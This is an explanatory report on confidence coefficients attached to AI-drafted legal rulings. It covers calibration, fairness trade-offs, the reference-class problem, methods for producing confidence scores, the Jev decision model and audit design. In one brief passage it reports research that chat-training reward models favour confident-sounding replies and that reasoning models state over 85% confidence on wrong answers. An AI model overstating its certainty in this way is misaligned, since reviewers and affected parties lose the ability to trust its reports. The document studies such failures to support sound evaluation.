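Suppose a system attaches a confidence coefficient of 95% to each of 1,000 rulings, and 950 of them are right. 900 of the cases are ordinary and 100 are unusual, say because the parties changed their contract orally. The system is right in 873 of the ordinary cases, or 97%, and in 77 of the unusual ones. The coefficient is accurate for the 1,000 rulings as a whole, but in the unusual cases the error probability is 23%, not the 5% a reader would infer. The overall figures don't show this because the ordinary cases have 18 fewer errors than expected and the unusual ones have 18 more.

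Calibration within groups rules this out by requiring the definition to hold in each group separately. The system would have to mark the ordinary cases 97% and the unusual ones 77%. Someone must still decide which groups to check, because checking every possible group would fail any system that makes mistakes. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, since anyone can collect a system's mistakes and call them a group. System A's 100 wrong rulings, for example, form a group with a stated confidence of 90% and an accuracy of zero.

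That group would make an unfair test because nobody could pick it out before learning the results. Dawid proposes a standard that is stricter than ordinary calibration but avoids this problem. A tester may form any subset using only the information the forecaster had, and the forecasts must match the results in each subset. If B sorted its drafts using the same files A had, A fails this standard despite its perfect record, because it gave 90% confidence to the 200 drafts of which only 58% are right.

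Groups can also differ in what is at stake. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, notes that calibration gives the number of events to expect but not which ones, which is enough only for someone who cares equally about each. Suppose 100 of B's 800 drafts marked 98% concern claims of $100,000 and the other 700 concern claims of $1,000. If the 16 errors are spread proportionally, they affect two large claims and 14 small ones, worth $214,000 in all. If all 16 affect large claims, the total is $1.6 million. The coefficient is calibrated on the 800 drafts in both cases. An agency that wants to predict the cost of its errors therefore needs the coefficient to be calibrated separately for large and small claims.

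### Calibration and equal error rates

A system can be calibrated within two groups and still make very different mistakes in them. Suppose software estimates the chance that each benefit claim is valid, and every estimate is either 80% or 20%. It grants the claims at 80% and refuses those at 20%, so each ruling has a coefficient of 80%. The estimates are calibrated in both regions where the agency works.

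| | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Valid claims | 500 | 320 |
| Granted at 80% | 500 (400 valid) | 200 (160 valid) |
| Refused at 20% | 500 (100 valid) | 800 (160 valid) |
| Rulings that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Valid claims refused | 20% | 50% |
| Invalid claims granted | 20% | 6% |

The coefficient and the overall accuracy it implies are correct in both regions, but someone with a valid claim has a 20% chance of being refused in region 1 and a 50% chance in region 2.

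Better engineering could shrink these errors, but only perfect prediction could make both kinds equal across the regions while keeping the estimates calibrated. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for any method of scoring, human or automated. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
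- People who have the property in question, such as a valid claim, receive the same average score in each group.
- People who lack it also receive the same average score in each group.

Scores can satisfy all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate. Even satisfying them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short proof. Let μ be the share of claims in a group that are valid. Let f be the average probability the software gives to invalid claims, and n the average amount by which valid claims fall short of 100%. In a calibrated group, the probabilities add up to the number of valid claims. Whatever the valid claims lack, the invalid ones must therefore make up:

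μ × n = (1 − μ) × f.

In region 1, μ is 0.5, so n and f are equal, both at 0.32. In region 2, μ is 0.32, so n has to be just over twice f, with n at 0.50 and f at about 0.24. Two groups with different base rates cannot have the same n and the same f unless both are zero, which is perfect prediction.

An agency can keep its scores calibrated and equalise one kind of error, but the method is unattractive. Pleiss and colleagues show that if the worse-served group's scores cannot be improved, the best option is to make the other group's scores worse by replacing a random selection of them with that group's base rate. To raise n in region 1 to 0.50, the agency would have to give every claimant there a score of 50% and ignore everything it knew about them. Relaxing the calibration requirement does not help much either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Stewart and colleagues that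 equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

ProPublica reported that risk scores produced unequal errors for Black and white defendants. In response, later analyses reported that the scores were about equally well calibrated for both groups, which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

The mathematics doesn't determine which condition to give up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases the choice on how the score is used. Equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal rates of false alarms may matter most for detention. A doctor who reads a score against one fixed threshold needs calibration, and a reviewer reading coefficients is in much the same position. For claimants whose refusals nobody will review, the share of valid claims refused matters more than calibration.

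### One party, one ruling

Even if a coefficient is calibrated in every group anyone thought to check, it describes a set of rulings, not the single ruling a party receives. Suppose system B drafts a ruling against a contractor and marks it 98%. The contractor can reply that the 98% describes 800 drafts, nearly all of them about other people. The contractor can add that this draft is either right or wrong, and that the accuracy of the others is no evidence about the terms of this contract.

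Lau and Biedermann (2020), in *Assessing AI Output in Legal Decision-Making with Nearest Neighbors*, illustrate the objection with an appeal court. The court could review a decision by looking at the lower court's reasons or at how often higher courts reverse that lower court, but nobody would tolerate an appeal decided on the reversal rate. They also criticise confidence scores for single answers. When IBM's Watson computer played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, it answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities, with a confidence of about 30%. They ask how anyone should weigh 30% against 20% or 40%, given that the score comes from the machine's internal workings and may behave differently for different kinds of question. They would rather show the decision-maker the most similar past cases.

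Calibration answers part of that complaint. If answers marked 30% turn out right 30% of the time, the number matches a frequency that can be observed outside the machine. But the worry about different kinds of question remains, and it leads to an old problem in probability theory, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named the problem of the reference class. A single event belongs to many classes, and the frequencies in those classes differ.

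Hu gives the example of Emily, a white woman aged 20 whose risk score of 8 is supposed to mean an 80% chance of some outcome. Among people with that score, 80% of white people and 80% of 20-year-olds have the outcome, but only 67.5% of women and 70% of white women aged 20 do. The score is calibrated by race and by age, yet Emily's probability still depends on which group she is counted in. Hu concludes that calibration within a group determines what a person's score means only if that group is the right one for the person, which advocates of the calibration test tend to assume without argument.

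Using ever narrower classes does not solve the problem. Dawid gives the example of an insurer who wants to know a man named Sam's risk of death. Each added detail shrinks the set of people who match Sam, until only he is left and there is no frequency to report. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) links this problem to statistical models that perform equally well overall but disagree about one person. Calibration does not prevent such disagreement, since system A gives 90% to a draft that system B marks 58%, and both figures are calibrated.

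Courts have heard a version of this argument about risk scores for violence. Hart and colleagues claimed in 2007 that such scores were "virtually meaningless" for individuals. In one of their examples, 35% of a category of 116 offenders committed further violence. They put the margin of error at 27 to 44% for the group, but at 3 to 91% for any one member. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, reply that the second range comes from misusing a formula. A group's risk is the average of its members' risks, and working out how much those risks differ takes data or assumptions beyond the group's results. Risk scores therefore supply only what Imrey and Dawid call an individualised risk, which is the frequency among people who share certain recorded features, and not an individual risk, which would belong to one person alone.

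The same distinction applies to the 200 drafts that B marks 58%. They may all be close calls on which 58% of judges would agree with the draft, or 116 may be plainly right and 84 plainly wrong because the system missed a clause any lawyer would notice. The record and the coefficient are the same in both cases. A reviewer who opens the file can correct nearly all the errors if they come from a missed clause, but if the drafts are close calls, reading more carefully will not reveal how the assigned judge would rule.

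The objection is correct that the coefficient leaves out whatever sets this case apart from others with the same number. But the number is still some evidence, because every other judgement of reliability also rests on a class of cases. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that basically all interpretations of probability face this reference-class problem, including those that treat probability as a person's degree of belief. A reviewer who feels 90% sure of a ruling is no more credible than a system that reports 90%, unless such feelings have usually proved right before. Under the *Daubert* standard for expert evidence, US courts ask for a method's "known or potential error rate", which Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, treats as something to estimate by statistical testing. That rate also comes from other uses of the method.

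Höltgen goes further and says that the reference-class problem is "not actually a problem". On this view, a probability is the output of a prediction method, not a property of the event, so nobody needs to find the one true class. People should choose a method that is calibrated on the sets of cases they care about. Dawid reaches a related result. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass his strict test on every subset the test allows, their forecasts must become practically identical over a long enough run. The probability of a single ruling is then almost fixed, but only relative to that information, and no general method guarantees forecasts that will pass the test.

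Höltgen's answer suits an agency better than the contractor. An agency deciding which of 1,000 drafts to send to a reviewer is choosing a policy, and it can name the sets of drafts on which it wants the predicted number of errors to match the actual number. The contractor cares about a single decision, and only a coefficient of 0% or 100% can be calibrated on a single decision. Höltgen accepts that someone who faces only a few grave decisions cannot count on calibration across them, and suggests more caution in such cases. Good calibration in the past still gives some reason, perhaps a weak one, to expect a small error on the next prediction.

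The reply also does not show that a coefficient is as good as reasons. If the draft overlooks a notice that the contractor served in time, the contractor can point to the notice in the file, and that settles the matter regardless of the other 799 cases. A coefficient of 98% can justify an official's decision to read other drafts first, but it contains no explanation of why the claim failed and nothing the contractor can check against the file.

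## How systems produce a confidence coefficient

The 98% on the contractor's draft could come from several calculations. Some measure how strongly a network favours one outcome over the others, or how much its answer varies when it runs again. Others estimate the chance of being right from a record of past answers. They all produce a number between 0 and 1, so a reviewer can't tell from the number alone which calculation was used.

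### From raw scores to probabilities

A classifier sorts inputs into fixed categories. A developer trains one on decided cases by adjusting its internal weights until it usually reproduces the recorded outcomes. For a new case, it first computes a raw score for each outcome. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

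Here z_i is the raw score for outcome i, e is about 2.718, and T is a setting called the temperature, which is normally 1.

Suppose the scores for a contractor's claim in a construction dispute are 3 for allowing it, 1 for allowing it in part and 0 for dismissing it. With T at 1, the three exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The system drafts a ruling for the contractor and attaches a confidence coefficient of 84%, which reflects the gaps between the scores. PAIR, a Google research group, treats such a value as a score that needs calibrating before anyone uses it as a probability.

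Training often penalises inaccurate probabilities, but only on cases in the training set. A large network can learn those cases so well that it gets nearly all of them right, and raising its probabilities towards 100% then improves its training results. It makes more mistakes on new cases, but the probabilities it gives are just as high.

The usual repair is temperature scaling, which Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, credit to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. It works as follows:

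1. The developer sets aside decided cases that the classifier did not train on.
2. The classifier computes its raw scores for them.
3. The developer tries different values of T and keeps the one that gives the recorded outcomes the highest probabilities overall, usually measured by the average of −ln p.
4. The system uses that T for every new case.

Ludwig, an open-source toolkit for building classifiers, includes this as a setting applied after training. In the construction dispute, a T of 2 halves the scores to 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. The draft still favours the contractor, but the coefficient falls from 84% to 63%. The lower coefficient is an improvement if about 63% of similar drafts turned out right. Someone who has only the probabilities can make the same correction by taking the square root of each and rescaling the results to add up to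 1.

A single T moves every leading probability in the same direction, so it can't correct a classifier that is overconfident about payment claims and underconfident about legal fees. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) point out in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* that it also can't improve separation when there are only two possible outcomes, because rescaling the scores leaves their ranking unchanged.

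### Switching off parts of the network

A classifier can also run several times on the same case with small changes to its network. This method, Monte Carlo dropout, is based on a training technique called dropout, in which the software randomly disables some of the network's units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout normally stops when training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, so each pass uses a slightly different network and gives a slightly different probability.

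Suppose a system makes 50 passes over each of two files. On the first file, every pass gives the contractor a probability between 68% and 72%. On the second, half of the passes give 95% and half give 45%. The first result suggests a close case that the network assesses consistently. The second suggests that the assessment depends on which units happened to be active, perhaps because the training data contained few similar cases. Both files average 70%, so a reviewer who sees only the average can't tell them apart. If the system displays a measure of spread instead, that number isn't a probability of being right.

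Azam, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *BayesJudge*, adapt this method to predicting legal judgments. They build on earlier work showing that dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible models and uses data to make some of them more credible than others. BayesJudge makes two additions:

- A prior, which is an assumption about the model's weights before it learns from any cases. It limits how far a few unusual cases can move the weights, which is useful because legal datasets are often small.
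- A kernel, which is a function that in effect maps the features of a text into a space with more dimensions, where a complicated relationship between facts and outcome may become a simple one.

Azam and colleagues want to let lawyers concentrate on low-confidence predictions instead of rechecking every one. But all the passes come from one network trained on one set of cases, so they can all follow the same outdated rule. The developer also chooses how many units to disable, and disabling a larger share generally makes the results for the same file vary more.

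### The probability of the next word

A language model writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each position, it uses softmax to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. When the answer is short, a developer can use the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote as a confidence coefficient.

Suppose a developer asks a model whether a contractor is entitled to payment and tells it to answer yes or no. The first token is "Yes" with 60% probability, "yes" with 8% and "No" with 17%. The other 15% is spread over words that might begin a longer reply. The developer adds the probabilities of the two spellings of yes to get 68%, discards the 15%, and divides 68 by 85 to get a confidence coefficient of 80%.

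When a label is several tokens long, the system adds up the tokens' log-probabilities to get the joint probability of the label. In an example from the documentation of GEPA, a prompt-optimisation tool, the label "Bills/Electricity" has four tokens whose log-probabilities add up to −0.14, a joint probability of 87%. According to the documentation, such figures are confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities. The calculation is useless for a full judgment. A text of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 99%, has a joint probability of about 0.004% even if the judgment is sound, because the model could have expressed the same result in many other ways.

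Even for a one-word answer, the confidence coefficient is the probability that the model writes that word next. Training a model to chat tends to weaken the connection between this probability and whether the answer is right. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) cites OpenAI's own figures for GPT-4 on a set of multiple-choice questions, where the expected calibration error rose from 0.007 before this training to 0.074 after it. The paper also cites evidence that a temperature adjustment largely reverses this rise. The probability can greatly overstate accuracy. *How Confident are AI Classifiers About Their Own Confidence?* describes a test that sorted records by body part, in which the chosen token mostly had a probability above 99.9%, but only 86% of the answers were right.

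The wording of a question also affects the result. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 480 pairs of questions, with one question asking whether a label applied and the other whether it did not. In 196 pairs, "no" had the higher token probability for both questions. A legal decision system with the same flaw could reject either "the notice was valid" or "the notice was not valid", depending on which question its developer had chosen.

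Many developers can't get these probabilities. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe, OpenAI returns probabilities for no more than the five most likely tokens at each position for its GPT-6 Luna model, and none when the model reasons before answering. Anthropic returns none. Even if the probabilities were available after reasoning, they would mostly reflect what the model had already written. Once a model has written three paragraphs in favour of the contractor, "allowed" is almost certain to be the next word.

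### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest method is to add "state your confidence as a percentage" to the prompt. This works with any language model, and the percentage can apply to a complicated answer as easily as a short one. But the model generates the percentage the same way it generates the rest of its text. Hume (2026) observes in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* that the probability that a model writes "90% confident" does not establish that its answer has a 90% chance of being right.

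The probabilities that language models state tend to cluster around a few values. When Li and colleagues prompted Qwen3.8-27B to state probabilities for their questions, its 960 answers contained only eight different values, and 70% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05.

Training may also encourage high confidence figures. Denney and DiGiuseppe cite research suggesting that the scoring models used in chat training give higher scores to confident-sounding replies regardless of quality, and a finding that reasoning models often report confidence above 85% for wrong answers. Yet for several earlier chat models, including GPT-4, stated confidence was often better calibrated than confidence based on how often the model repeated an answer, in some cases with half the calibration error.

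The choice of method can reverse the direction of a model's bias. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 100%. For Qwen3.8-27B, they added up to 74% on average when Li and colleagues read them from the tokens, and to 105% when the model stated them. A developer who reports "the model's confidence" therefore has to say how they obtained it.

### Agreement among repeated answers

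A developer can instead run the same file through a language model ten times and count the answers. If eight answers allow the claim and two dismiss it, the coefficient for allowing it is 80%. This method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with models whose token probabilities are unavailable. Radharapu and colleagues found that ten runs gave the best results in their tests, using about ten times as much computation as one run.

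The runs differ because the model selects each token at random according to its softmax probabilities. The temperature in the formula controls how random the selection is. When the temperature is close to zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so all ten drafts tend to agree and the coefficient approaches 100% on every file. At a high temperature the drafts differ more, so the coefficient depends partly on a setting unrelated to the case.

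Ten runs also give only a rough estimate. If the model would allow a claim in 80% of runs in the long run, all ten would still allow it about 11% of the time. And someone has to decide which answers count as the same. Awards of $52,000 and $51,800 might come from the same reasoning with one rounding difference, or from different views of the defective work.

Ten matching drafts lack the independence that the Condorcet jury theorem requires, so they are not equivalent to a unanimous panel of judges. If the model consistently misreads a payment clause, all ten drafts will contain the same error and the coefficient will be 100%. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, so it helps identify files where the model's answer varies, but not errors the model makes every time.

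### Predicting errors from the network's internal state

While a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small predictor that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model's answer is right. It's usually little more than a weighted sum. Adding a probe doesn't change the language model.

Radharapu and colleagues built probes for models that compare two AI-written answers and choose the better one. (Researchers call these models "judges", but the test involved no legal cases.) They collected thousands of choices, marked each as right or wrong, and recorded the models' activations at the last token. They then fitted the probes' weights to minimise the Brier score, so the probes learned to estimate the probability that a choice was right, not only to sort right choices from wrong ones.

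They compared the probe with stated confidence and with agreement among ten answers for one model, Llama 70B. The figures are expected calibration errors, so lower is better.

| Test | Stated confidence | Agreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness questions of the kind used in training | 0.131 | 0.208 | 0.025 |
| JudgeBench, a hard test not used in training | 0.145 | 0.243 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench, an easier test not used in training | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.067 |

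The probe did far better than the other methods on the kind of question it was trained on and kept a smaller lead on the harder new test. It came last on the easier new test, which Radharapu and colleagues attribute to its cautious estimates. Stated confidence that is too high on hard questions is about right on easy ones, where the model is nearly always correct.

A probe comes closer than the earlier methods to measuring the chance of error directly, because its developer trains it on errors. But it needs access to the network's internals, which companies that offer their models only through an online service generally withhold. It also needs many answers that someone has marked right or wrong against a reference outcome.

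### Decision models and honest probabilities

A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first model to carry that label, in September 2026. Almeida (2026), the company's founder, calls it a "System One" model in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, after the psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, prefers "decision models", a name he credits to Maggie Appleton.

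A user sends Jev a text, such as a case file, with one or more questions about it. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types:

- A Choice question selects one option from a list, such as allow, allow in part or dismiss.
- A Score question places the text on a scale of ordered levels, such as the seriousness of a breach.
- A Noul question, short for Bernoulli, returns the probability that a statement is true.

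Jev evaluates each question separately. It can choose the wrong answer from the list, but it can't return an answer that isn't on the list. Almeida's statement that it "can't hallucinate" is accurate only in that narrow sense.

The company calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, and its aim is calibration, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using a reward for each answer. The reward can be a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, because the model then does best when the confidence it reports for an answer matches how often answers like it are correct.

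Suppose 70% of a certain kind of ruling are right, and the model reports a probability p for each. Its average Brier score, which here acts as a penalty, is

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)².

No report can remove the 0.21, which comes from the uncertainty of the rulings themselves. The second part is zero only when p is 0.7, so both exaggeration and excessive caution cost something. The logarithmic penalty, −ln of the probability given to what actually happened, has the same property. A penalty equal to the plain distance between the report and the outcome does not:

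| Reported probability | Average squared penalty | Average plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the plain distance, the model would do best by always reporting 100%. If the reward depended only on whether the chosen answer was right, the model would have no reason to report one probability over another.

Nobody outside the company can check which rule it uses. Denney and DiGiuseppe note that TypeSafe AI does not publish the reward, the training data or the architecture. Hume sent Jev about 10,000 queries and inferred that it reads probabilities directly from a language model's internal representations. If so, Jev would be something like a large probe trained together with its network, but Hume acknowledges that much of this account is speculative.

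Even with a proper scoring rule, a model that can't distinguish good drafts from bad ones would give every draft the same coefficient, as system A does. The model also learns the frequencies of its training cases, which may not hold elsewhere. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, used Jev to sort customer messages into 77 categories. Jev was right on 97.5% of the answers it marked 1.0, but on only 44% of those it marked 0.6 to 0.7. Fitting one temperature on 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third.

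Jev's answers to related questions are also sometimes inconsistent. Li and colleagues asked it separately whether each of three mutually exclusive labels applied. The three probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14. For the same label, a yes/no question and a choice question gave probabilities that differed by 0.09 on average. A developer who wants probabilities for allowing, partly allowing and dismissing a claim should therefore ask one Choice question, whose probabilities always add up to 1, instead of three Noul questions.

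### The trap in Jev's "confidence" field

For a Choice question, Jev returns a probability for every option and a separate field called "confidence". The name suggests a probability of being right, but the field contains something else. He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*, give the documented formula. With K options and a top probability of p,

confidence = (p − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K).

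The formula measures how far the top probability has moved from an even split towards certainty. With two options, an even split is 50%, so a top probability of 90% has moved 40 of the 50 points towards 100%, and the field contains 0.80. A reviewer who took 0.80 as the chance of being right would expect 20 errors in 100 such rulings. If the underlying probabilities are calibrated, there will be about 10.

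The same 90% produces a different figure when the list of options is longer:

| Options | Confidence when the top probability is 90% | Top probability when confidence is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 93.3% |
| 5 | 0.875 | 92% |
| 10 | 0.889 | 91% |

If a court office decides that drafts with confidence of at least 0.90 need only a quick check, the rule requires a probability of at least 95% when the options are allow and dismiss, but 93.3% once someone adds "allow in part". The probability equals the confidence multiplied by 1 − 1/K, plus 1/K, where K is the number of options. It is easier to use the probabilities directly, as Denney and DiGiuseppe do after finding that the confidence field adds nothing to them.

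Noul questions have no confidence field because the figure they return is already a probability. If the question is whether the claim should succeed and the system drafts a dismissal, the developer must subtract that figure from 1 to get the confidence in the dismissal.

Score questions use another formula, which takes the distance between levels into account. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) explains that it compares how far the probabilities spread from the most likely level with how far an even distribution would spread from the middle of the scale. For example, probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% give a confidence of 0.40 in a Choice question, but 0.10 in a Score question with the most likely level at one end of the scale, because some of the probability lies two levels away.

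Published examples don't always match the formula. *Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide, reproduces a response from the company's quick-start page in which the top probability among three options is 0.840 and the confidence is 0.596. The documented formula gives 0.76, while one based on entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, gives about 0.59. The example may therefore come from a version that calculated confidence differently. A developer who stores only the confidence field could find that its meaning has changed between versions.

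### One number for ten findings

All of these methods work best on a single question with a short list of answers. A drafted judgment contains many findings, for example that the parties had a contract, that the contractor finished the work, that notice arrived in time and that the deductions were reasonable. A single coefficient might be the confidence in the final outcome, the confidence in the weakest finding, the average confidence across findings or the chance that every finding is right.

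Suppose a draft has ten findings, each with a 98% chance of being right. If errors in the findings are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. About 18 of every 100 such drafts would then contain at least one wrong finding, even though each finding looks safe on its own. The table compares this draft with one that has nine findings at 99% and one at 60%.

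| Possible coefficient | Ten findings at 98% | Nine at 99%, one at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Average finding | 98% | 95% |
| Weakest finding | 98% | 60% |
| All ten right, if independent | 82% | 55% |

The 95% average is the most misleading figure here, because it conceals the one finding that a reviewer should read closely.

Errors in a judgment are rarely independent. If five findings depend on the same witness, a mistake about that witness may make all five wrong. If each of ten findings has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right ranges from 80%, if no draft contains more than one error, to 98%, if errors always occur together. A wrong finding may not change the outcome, since a claim may fail on two grounds when either would be enough.

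The same arithmetic applies when a model is asked directly about the whole set. Two things can't both be true more often than one of them is. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. On a well-known version of the question, Jev chose correctly 500 times out of 500. On an adapted version, it chose the impossible answer 500 times out of 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 further tasks of this kind, it broke the rule in 54% of responses.

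A system could instead attach a coefficient to each finding. Abbasli and colleagues do this for general text. One model splits an answer into short factual claims, and each claim is scored by how often it recurs in repeated answers, by stated confidence or token probabilities, or by a mix of these. They can then combine the claim scores into one by taking the average or the minimum. A reviewer who sees "notice arrived in time: 60%" knows which finding is uncertain and which document to check.

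Separate scores don't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently, though. On questions containing a false premise, the method gave GPT-4o an expected calibration error of 0.412, against 0.118 for temperature scaling of the whole answer. Legal files contain many contested premises, because each party describes the facts in its own favour.

### Reasons from one process, a number from another

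A confidence coefficient often can't rate the reasons shown with it, although a reviewer who sees both on the same page may assume that it does. He et al. note that Jev writes no explanation, so a system that used Jev to choose an outcome would need a language model to write the judgment. If the draft judgment appeared beside a coefficient of 92%, that number would come from Jev, and the language model that wrote the reasons would have had no part in calculating it.

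The factors behind the number might not appear in the reasons. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a shoplifting case to sentence on a scale from three to nine months, preceded by a statement of the sum of two dice. For the same case, the average sentence was 6.34 months when the dice came to 2 and 6.81 months when they came to 12. If a language model then wrote reasons for the longer sentence, it would probably discuss the theft and the offender, not the dice. However, Jev's confidence was low in this test, averaging no more than 18% for any roll.

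When the same language model writes reasons and then states a percentage, the reasons can influence the percentage, but nothing forces it to fall if one of them is bad. A probe that reads the activations after the last word has a similar limitation, because its developer trained it on whether answers were right, not on whether the arguments for them were sound. Suppose a draft with a confidence of 92% relies on clause 14 of the contract, and the reviewer finds that clause 14 concerns insurance. The reviewer can strike out the paragraph, but the 92% stays the same, and the reviewer can't tell whether the misreading contributed to it.

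## How to test stated confidence against actual error rates

Whichever calculation produced a coefficient, only a comparison with checked rulings can establish whether 92% means 92%. Developers rarely publish one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense read the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration figures in none of them. Such figures would in any case describe general test questions, so a court or agency has to test the coefficient on its own cases. It can do so in eight steps:

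1. Choose the reference outcome and write down what counts as a match.
2. Take cases that are later than those the developer used to build the system.
3. Record each draft and its coefficient before anyone reviews it.
4. Draw a random audit sample that includes high-confidence rulings.
5. Have people decide the sampled cases without seeing the draft or the coefficient.
6. Reweight the results to represent all the rulings.
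7. Compare accuracy with stated confidence, and give an interval for every figure.
8. Repeat the audit when the cases or the law change.

### Before anyone draws a sample

An agency should choose its reference outcome before seeing the results, because otherwise it can pick the one that makes the system look best. It should also decide beforehand on details such as how close two awards must be to count as the same. Reversal rates are a poor substitute for a reference outcome because only some losing parties appeal.

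Old cases are risky test material because a language model may have been trained on the decisions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, drew 500 questions from published decisions of US federal appeals courts. They changed the names of people and companies because the models had almost certainly been trained on the originals. A model might still match the facts to the original case, so cases decided after its training ended are safer. Files that the developer used to adjust the coefficient, for example by temperature scaling, are also risky because the adjusted coefficient will fit them better than new files. The agency therefore needs one set of cases for adjusting and a later set for testing.

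The log should contain the draft, the coefficient, the exact question and the version of the software. It matters when the coefficient is calculated, because the reviewer's input can affect it. The AI Arbitrator, for instance, takes the arbitrator's feedback on each issue before it drafts the award. A coefficient calculated after that feedback would partly measure agreement with the arbitrator. The log must also keep the drafts that reviewers discarded, or the test will omit the worst ones.

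### Why the files already checked are not enough

Most agencies have already checked some rulings, usually because the coefficient was low or a party complained, so the checked rulings are not typical. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, and Arifin and Yusof (2025) note in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* that it distorts estimates of a test's accuracy.

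Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 patients; 75 of them have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the biopsied patients are representative of their groups, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan detected only 57% of all cancers.

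A court that mostly checks drafts with low coefficients can make the same mistake. It would believe that low coefficients flag 91% of the wrong drafts when they actually flag 57%, and all the errors it missed would be in drafts with higher coefficients.

Correcting the figures afterwards works badly when few of the cases that looked safe were checked. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of two, the corrected figure would have risen from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had a biopsy, and patients with high test results were more likely to have one. The estimates of separation were about as imprecise as those from a study of 100 patients who were all checked.

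To test stated confidence, an agency should draw files at random from every confidence band, including the highest. Suppose it has logged 10,000 drafts on payment claims, of which 7,000 have coefficients of 90% or more, 2,000 have coefficients between 70% and 90%, and 1,000 have coefficients below 70%. It draws 200 drafts at random from each band.

### Deciding the sampled cases again

Checkers who see a draft tend to agree with it. If 60 of 1,000 sampled drafts are wrong and the checkers approve half of those, the measured error rate will be 3% instead of 6%. If the checkers also see a stated confidence such as "98%", they may be most lenient with high-confidence drafts, where errors are most likely to go unnoticed.

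*Governance by Evidence* (2025) describes a blind audit of an automated pipeline that matched data used in published prediction models to the laws regulating it. A human reviewer checked 1,000 of 19,405 records and saw the source text and the legal fragments, but not the software's labels or reasons. Based on the audit, the study multiplied its counts of regulated items by about 0.415. In an audit of rulings, the checkers should likewise see only the parties' submissions and exhibits. They decide the case, and someone else compares their decision with the draft ruling.

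Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose the software is wrong in 1% of cases with two possible outcomes, and the checkers are independently wrong in 5%. They will disagree in about 5.9% of cases, so an audit that counts every disagreement as a software error will report nearly six times the true error rate. A panel can resolve each disagreement by reading both outcomes without knowing which came from the software.

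The agency should check drafts the same way in every confidence band. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that accuracy figures come out too high when positive results get a better reference test than negative ones. An agency would have the same problem if it sent low-confidence drafts to a panel and high-confidence drafts to one hurried clerk, who would miss more errors.

Because blind checking takes as long as deciding the case, an agency may be tempted to let a second language model do it. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, examined when this saves human work. People still have to measure how often the second model accepts right answers, s, and how often it accepts wrong ones, a. If it accepts a share q of all answers, the true share of right answers is

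(q − a) ÷ (s − a).

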